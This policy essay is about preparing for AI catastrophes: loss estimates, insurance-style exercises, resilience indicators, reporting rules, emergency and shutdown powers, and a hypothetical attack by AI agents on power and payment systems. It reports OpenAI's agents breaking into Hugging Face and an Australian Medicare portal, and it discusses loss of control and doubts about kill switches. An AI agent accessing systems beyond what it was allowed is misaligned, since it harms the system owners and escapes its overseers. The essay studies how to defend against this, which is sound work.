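expected yearly loss = λ × ξ

Suppose that past events suggest a 2% yearly chance of a $10 billion loss, or $200 million a year on average. The agency imagines a new event that would cost $200 billion, and the underwriters give it a 0.5% yearly chance. This event adds $1 billion a year to the expected loss, so an estimate based on history alone would have missed five sixths of the total. If the underwriters gave the event a 0.01% chance, it would add only $20 million. The method can therefore calm fears as well as raise them. Carpenter and colleagues want the storytellers to work independently of the underwriters because people who have spent weeks on a plot may come to find it too plausible.

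Some researchers already make calculations of this kind. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers what would happen if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make pathogens as complex as influenza and helped them plan attacks. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1%. The expected harm would be 12,000 extra deaths a year, or about $100 billion. These figures imply that in most years nobody would die from such an attack, but that each epidemic would kill about 1.4 million people on average.

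#### The terrorism insurance model

Every year, the US Treasury sends insurers a scenario for a terrorist attack and asks what it would cost them, under a programme that Congress created after the attacks of September 11, 2001. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar exercise for AI.

In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia and, at about the same time, attack a large cloud provider with malicious software. The Treasury gives insurers the coordinates of the crash and tells them to assume that the provider restores its service within a week. Insurers then estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers, and how much of those losses the government would have to pay. All but the smallest insurers must take part. The programme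 costs $4 million to $7 million a year, while the losses from one modelled attack on nuclear power plants exceeded $240 billion.

Adapting this to AI would be harder than Carpenter and colleagues' comparison suggests. The Treasury mostly asks about losses, so an AI version would also have to estimate probabilities, and underwriters have no record to base them on. Insured losses also leave out much of what people would suffer. Terrorist attacks usually affect one place, but an AI failure could, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge, spread across borders and cause other failures. The proposal is still worth trying, because even a poor estimate of losses can reveal which services depend on the same cloud provider, and finding out would cost little.

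### Measuring whether a country could cope

A loss estimate depends on how well people respond. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose measuring this with three kinds of indicators. Vulnerability covers conditions that expose a society to harm, such as heavy dependence on digital services. Coping capacity covers the resources it can use immediately after a shock, including emergency teams, security professionals and medical stockpiles. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training more security staff and requiring safer software.

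Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using public data. They found room for improvement in medical stockpiles, screening of chemical and biological purchases, and the government's cybersecurity. But they could not say whether Australia was resilient enough, because nobody has defined "enough" and many of their sources only ranked countries against each other. They also left out loss of control, for which suitable measures do not yet exist.

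A national average can hide poor preparation in hospitals if banks are well prepared, so planners would learn more from separate results for each essential service. This would be especially useful if they tested the figures in exercises, because a hospital may own a generator that has not run for years.

### Emergency duties and powers that exist now

Governments have made more progress on reporting incidents than on stopping them.

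| Rule | Who must report | When |
|---|---|---|
| **California's frontier AI law** | Developers of frontier models | Within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| **The EU's AI Act** | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
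| **The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity** | Operators of essential services, such as electricity and water | A first warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 |

Developers in California report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Reportable incidents include a loss of control that injures someone and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law's threshold for catastrophic risk matches the one in the Belfer Center's pre-mortem. OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal would probably not have qualified. The 15-day reporting period also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, and OpenAI often took months to discover its incidents.

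Some governments can also give orders. If the US president declares a grid security emergency, the energy secretary can tell power companies what to do. British ministers can make emergency regulations, which lapse after 30 days. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or recall a general-purpose AI model, and can fine a developer that refuses. But that procedure is designed for regulating products and may be too slow for an attack, which could be over in a day. In the United States, a bipartisan bill would require a "kill switch" on advanced AI, but Curi reports that experts doubt anyone could turn off all AI systems.

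National plans have other gaps. Mengesha and colleagues explain that Britain's security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those it considers less likely than once in 100,000 years. It also treats AI as something that worsens other risks over time, rather than as a possible emergency in itself. But Britain does test its general ability to respond. In 2026, it assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities and, for the first time, had a separate team challenge the results.

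Governments also lack people who understand the technology. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, has about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, including part of a loan. The think tank IFP estimates that even a limited version of the centre needs $26 million a year. Private companies hold most of the information about what models can do and how they have failed, so an official with full legal authority may have to ask the company responsible for an incident what is happening.

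### Agreements drafted before a crisis

Countries also need to act together when an attack crosses borders. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) predicts that rivalry between the United States and China will prevent a durable international system until a crisis makes inaction worse than cooperation. It says crises are not desirable, but recommends that governments have agreements ready when one comes.

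Its main precedent is the agreement to phase down HFCs, refrigerant gases that warm the climate. American officials had a full draft years before enough countries were willing to sign. When the politics changed, governments could move relatively quickly, and they adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

A draft on AI would have to settle the main obligations and how to enforce them, but let negotiators add or remove other parts to suit the crisis. For example, one part might require countries to share evidence about a biological attack, and another might let them ask each other to shut down servers. Chatham House also suggests agreeing on "red lines", levels of danger that would trigger these procedures. It wants direct lines of communication between officials, and teams of technical experts from allied countries who have worked together before.

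The HFC case is an encouraging precedent but an easy one. Countries already had a treaty on related gases, substitutes existed, and nobody had to decide anything within hours. Chatham House's study of the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry attack and COVID-19 provides stronger evidence. It found that responses worked best when they used existing institutions and monitoring, and that attempts to build these afterwards were likely to fail. Three cases cannot establish a rule, but it is hard to see how officials could recruit and train a team during an attack.

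### A worked emergency: days without power or payments

Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a hypothetical cyberattack that shuts down hospitals, blacks out cities and disrupts government. The following example is invented, and its numbers are illustrative. Criminals run a group of AI agents on rented servers, using an open-weight model. The agents break into a company whose software helps maintain equipment at banks and power companies in three neighbouring countries. At 7 a.m. on a Monday in January, card payments start to fail. By 9 a.m., 20 million people have no electricity.

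Each victim sees only part of the attack. The banks notice failed payments, the power companies notice disconnected substations, and engineers at both suspect a fault in their own systems. Somebody has to compare the reports to discover the shared supplier. European power companies have 24 hours to send their first warning, so a company could legally wait until Tuesday morning. Detection would be much faster if banks, power companies and telephone networks already had a joint desk staffed all night.

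Defenders then urgently need to know how the attackers are getting in. Governments also want to know who the attackers are, but that can usually wait, and a wrong answer could lead a government to retaliate against a country that had nothing to do with the attack. There might not even be a human attacker. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nine days passed before OpenAI connected them to the breach. The three governments should therefore say publicly what they do not know. Chatham House recommends that they investigate and name culprits jointly, since disputes over the origin of COVID-19 fed conspiracy theories and damaged later cooperation.

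By noon, the cyber agency in one country wants every customer to disconnect the supplier's software. Disconnecting it would also stop payments at banks that are still working, so the agency's director asks for a minister's approval, and the minister waits for a cabinet meeting the next day. If the number of affected organisations doubles every six hours, a delay of 24 hours multiplies it by 16. Governments should decide beforehand who can order a disconnection, for how long, and who compensates a bank for obeying an order that proves unnecessary. Chatham House recommends emergency powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions, with limits set by courts and full disclosure of how officials used them.

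Isolation comes next. Power companies cut the links between their offices and the equipment that controls the grid, and cloud providers suspend the servers the agents are using. The developer of a closed model could also close the attackers' accounts, but the developer of an open-weight model can do nothing, and the criminals may have copies of it elsewhere. Isolation also causes harm, because a hospital that disconnects from the network loses access to test results from outside laboratories. Staff must know which connections they can cut without endangering patients.

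When automated systems fail, people have to work by hand. In December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours, partly by driving to substations and operating the switches themselves. A company that has automated its substations and dismissed those engineers could not do this. Shops can accept cash if customers have any and the tills open without electricity. Hospitals can use generators, but one with two days of fuel needs a delivery before it runs out, and the fuel depot needs power for its pumps and a way to be paid. Mobile phone masts may run on batteries for only a few hours, after which the engineers cannot call each other.

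Restarting a grid is slow even without an attacker. After a technical failure blacked out Spain and Portugal in April 2025, operators restored most of the supply by the next morning, helped by hydroelectric plants and by power from France and Morocco. In the invented case, the neighbouring countries are in trouble too, and operators must also make sure the agents are out of each system before reconnecting it. If they have to clean 20,000 computers at 45 minutes each, the work takes 15,000 hours. That is seven and a half days for 200 technicians working ten hours a day, or two and a half days for 600. Nobody could train the other 400 that week, but governments could sign contracts beforehand with companies that employ them.

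Once power is restored, investigators need records that show what happened. Victims may have erased them while cleaning their machines, and the companies' lawyers may advise silence. A review of the catastrophe should be independent, have access to developers' records, and report by a fixed date. Otherwise, it may become a search for someone to blame, and the supplier may still have the same access a year later.

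| Stage | What to buy beforehand | What to agree beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| **Detection** | Sensors, and staff on duty at all hours | One place to which banks, power companies and AI developers all report |
| **Attribution** | Secure storage for records, and trained investigators | How countries share evidence, and what they announce before they are certain |
| **Authority to act** | Phones that work without the public network | Who gives each order, its time limit, and who pays for mistakes |
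| **Isolation** | Switches that separate control equipment from office networks | Which connections to cut first, and how to reach cloud providers |
| **Manual fallback** | Fuel, cash, paper forms, and batteries for phone masts | Which customers get fuel first, and how shops and suppliers will be paid later |
| **Restoration** | Offline backups, spare parts, and equipment for restarting power stations | Order of reconnection, and contracts for extra technicians |
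| **Review** | Investigators with their own budget | Access to records, legal protection for witnesses, and a date for the report |

Most of these measures would also help in a storm or after an ordinary software fault. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, and people had to repair many of them by hand. Planners can therefore justify much of the spending without settling any argument about AI.

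### Short or long, recoverable or irreversible

The best preparations depend on how long the reactive period lasts. Suppose a measure costs K to set up and m a year to maintain, and takes b years to build. Once it is ready, it saves an average of s a year, which is the yearly chance of an emergency multiplied by the loss that the measure would avoid. Ignoring interest, it is worth buying if the reactive period lasts T years and

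(T − b) × (s − m) > K

A programme to replace old control equipment might cost $1 billion, need $50 million a year in upkeep and take three years. If there is a 5% yearly chance of an emergency in which it would save $6 billion, its expected saving, s, is $300 million a year. The programme pays for itself only if the reactive period lasts more than seven years. A set of exercises and emergency contracts might cost $10 million to set up and $10 million a year to maintain, and be ready in three months. If it would save $1 billion in the same emergency, it pays for itself within six months.

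This reasoning works for harm that people can recover from. Society cannot make up for an irreversible loss later, so in those cases the money should go to stopping the harm before it is complete. In Mengesha and colleagues' pilot, the capabilities that only existential scenarios required were all ways to contain AI systems through the computing power, models, deployed products or infrastructure they depend on.

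| | Harm that people can recover from | Irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Reactive period of a few years** | Emergency contracts, cash, paper procedures, exercises with existing staff | Authority to halt training and shut down data centres, rehearsed with their operators; DNA screening; stocks of protective equipment |
| **Reactive period of decades** | Replacing old systems, training engineers, spare transformers, disaster insurance | Vaccine research, lasting inspection of large computing sites, regular tests of shutdown powers |

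Nobody knows which row applies, so a planner can start with the quick measures, which are useful in either case, and then order the slow ones that would also help in ordinary emergencies. Large power transformers can take years to arrive, so waiting for certainty uses up time needed for the slow measures. If the emergency is decades away, the main danger is neglect, since stockpiles expire and experienced staff retire. A planner with only a few years mainly risks spending them all on a system that isn't finished in time.

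Mengesha and colleagues compared several rules a government might use to set priorities. Under most of them, mobilising institutions quickly and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top. Such coordination helps in almost any emergency but is seldom enough on its own. When the researchers counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis outright, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing deployed systems in 32%.

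### Does preparing for disaster weaken prevention?

People who expect to survive an accident may take less care to avoid it. Developers might use emergency plans to argue against limits on their models, and governments may prefer buying generators to confronting a powerful industry. This objection to emergency planning is most serious if the public pays for the recovery while developers keep the profits. The terrorism insurance programme addresses a similar problem by making insurers pay part of the losses and, in some cases, recovering the government's share through later charges on premiums. An AI programme could charge developers in the same way.

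Preparation can also make prevention more likely. Ministers who discover in an exercise that they cannot stop a model may regulate it sooner. Many preparations, such as separating control equipment from office networks, also keep attackers out. There is little direct evidence on whether preparing for AI catastrophes does more to encourage prevention or to weaken it. The objection that it weakens prevention is therefore a reason to give prevention its own budget and deadlines, but a poor reason to leave hospitals without fuel. The objection is stronger where the harm is irreversible.

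Governments may also wait for a disaster to prompt reform. Chatham House notes that Chernobyl led to international nuclear safety rules and the 2008 crisis to stricter banking rules, although experts had long understood both risks. These examples leave out crises that led to no reform. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht doubts that a "wake-up call" will revive international efforts, and thinks this becomes less likely as policymakers get used to AI progress.

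When reform does follow a disaster, it may be bad. After September 11, senior American officials immediately pressed to strike Iraq, which had not carried out the attacks. Breaking Defense warns that a major AI-enabled attack could bring heavy-handed rules, including compulsory data collection and surveillance. Frightened legislators are also likely to use whatever draft is available, and in 2026 AI companies were working to secure influence over those drafts.

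Drafting laws early reduces this danger only if people outside the industry can see and criticise the drafts. Legislators could debate emergency powers in public now, include an expiry date and a right of appeal, and require a new vote to renew them. They could also pass the measures that are justified even without a disaster, such as a duty to promptly tell a computer system's owner when an AI agent has broken into it.
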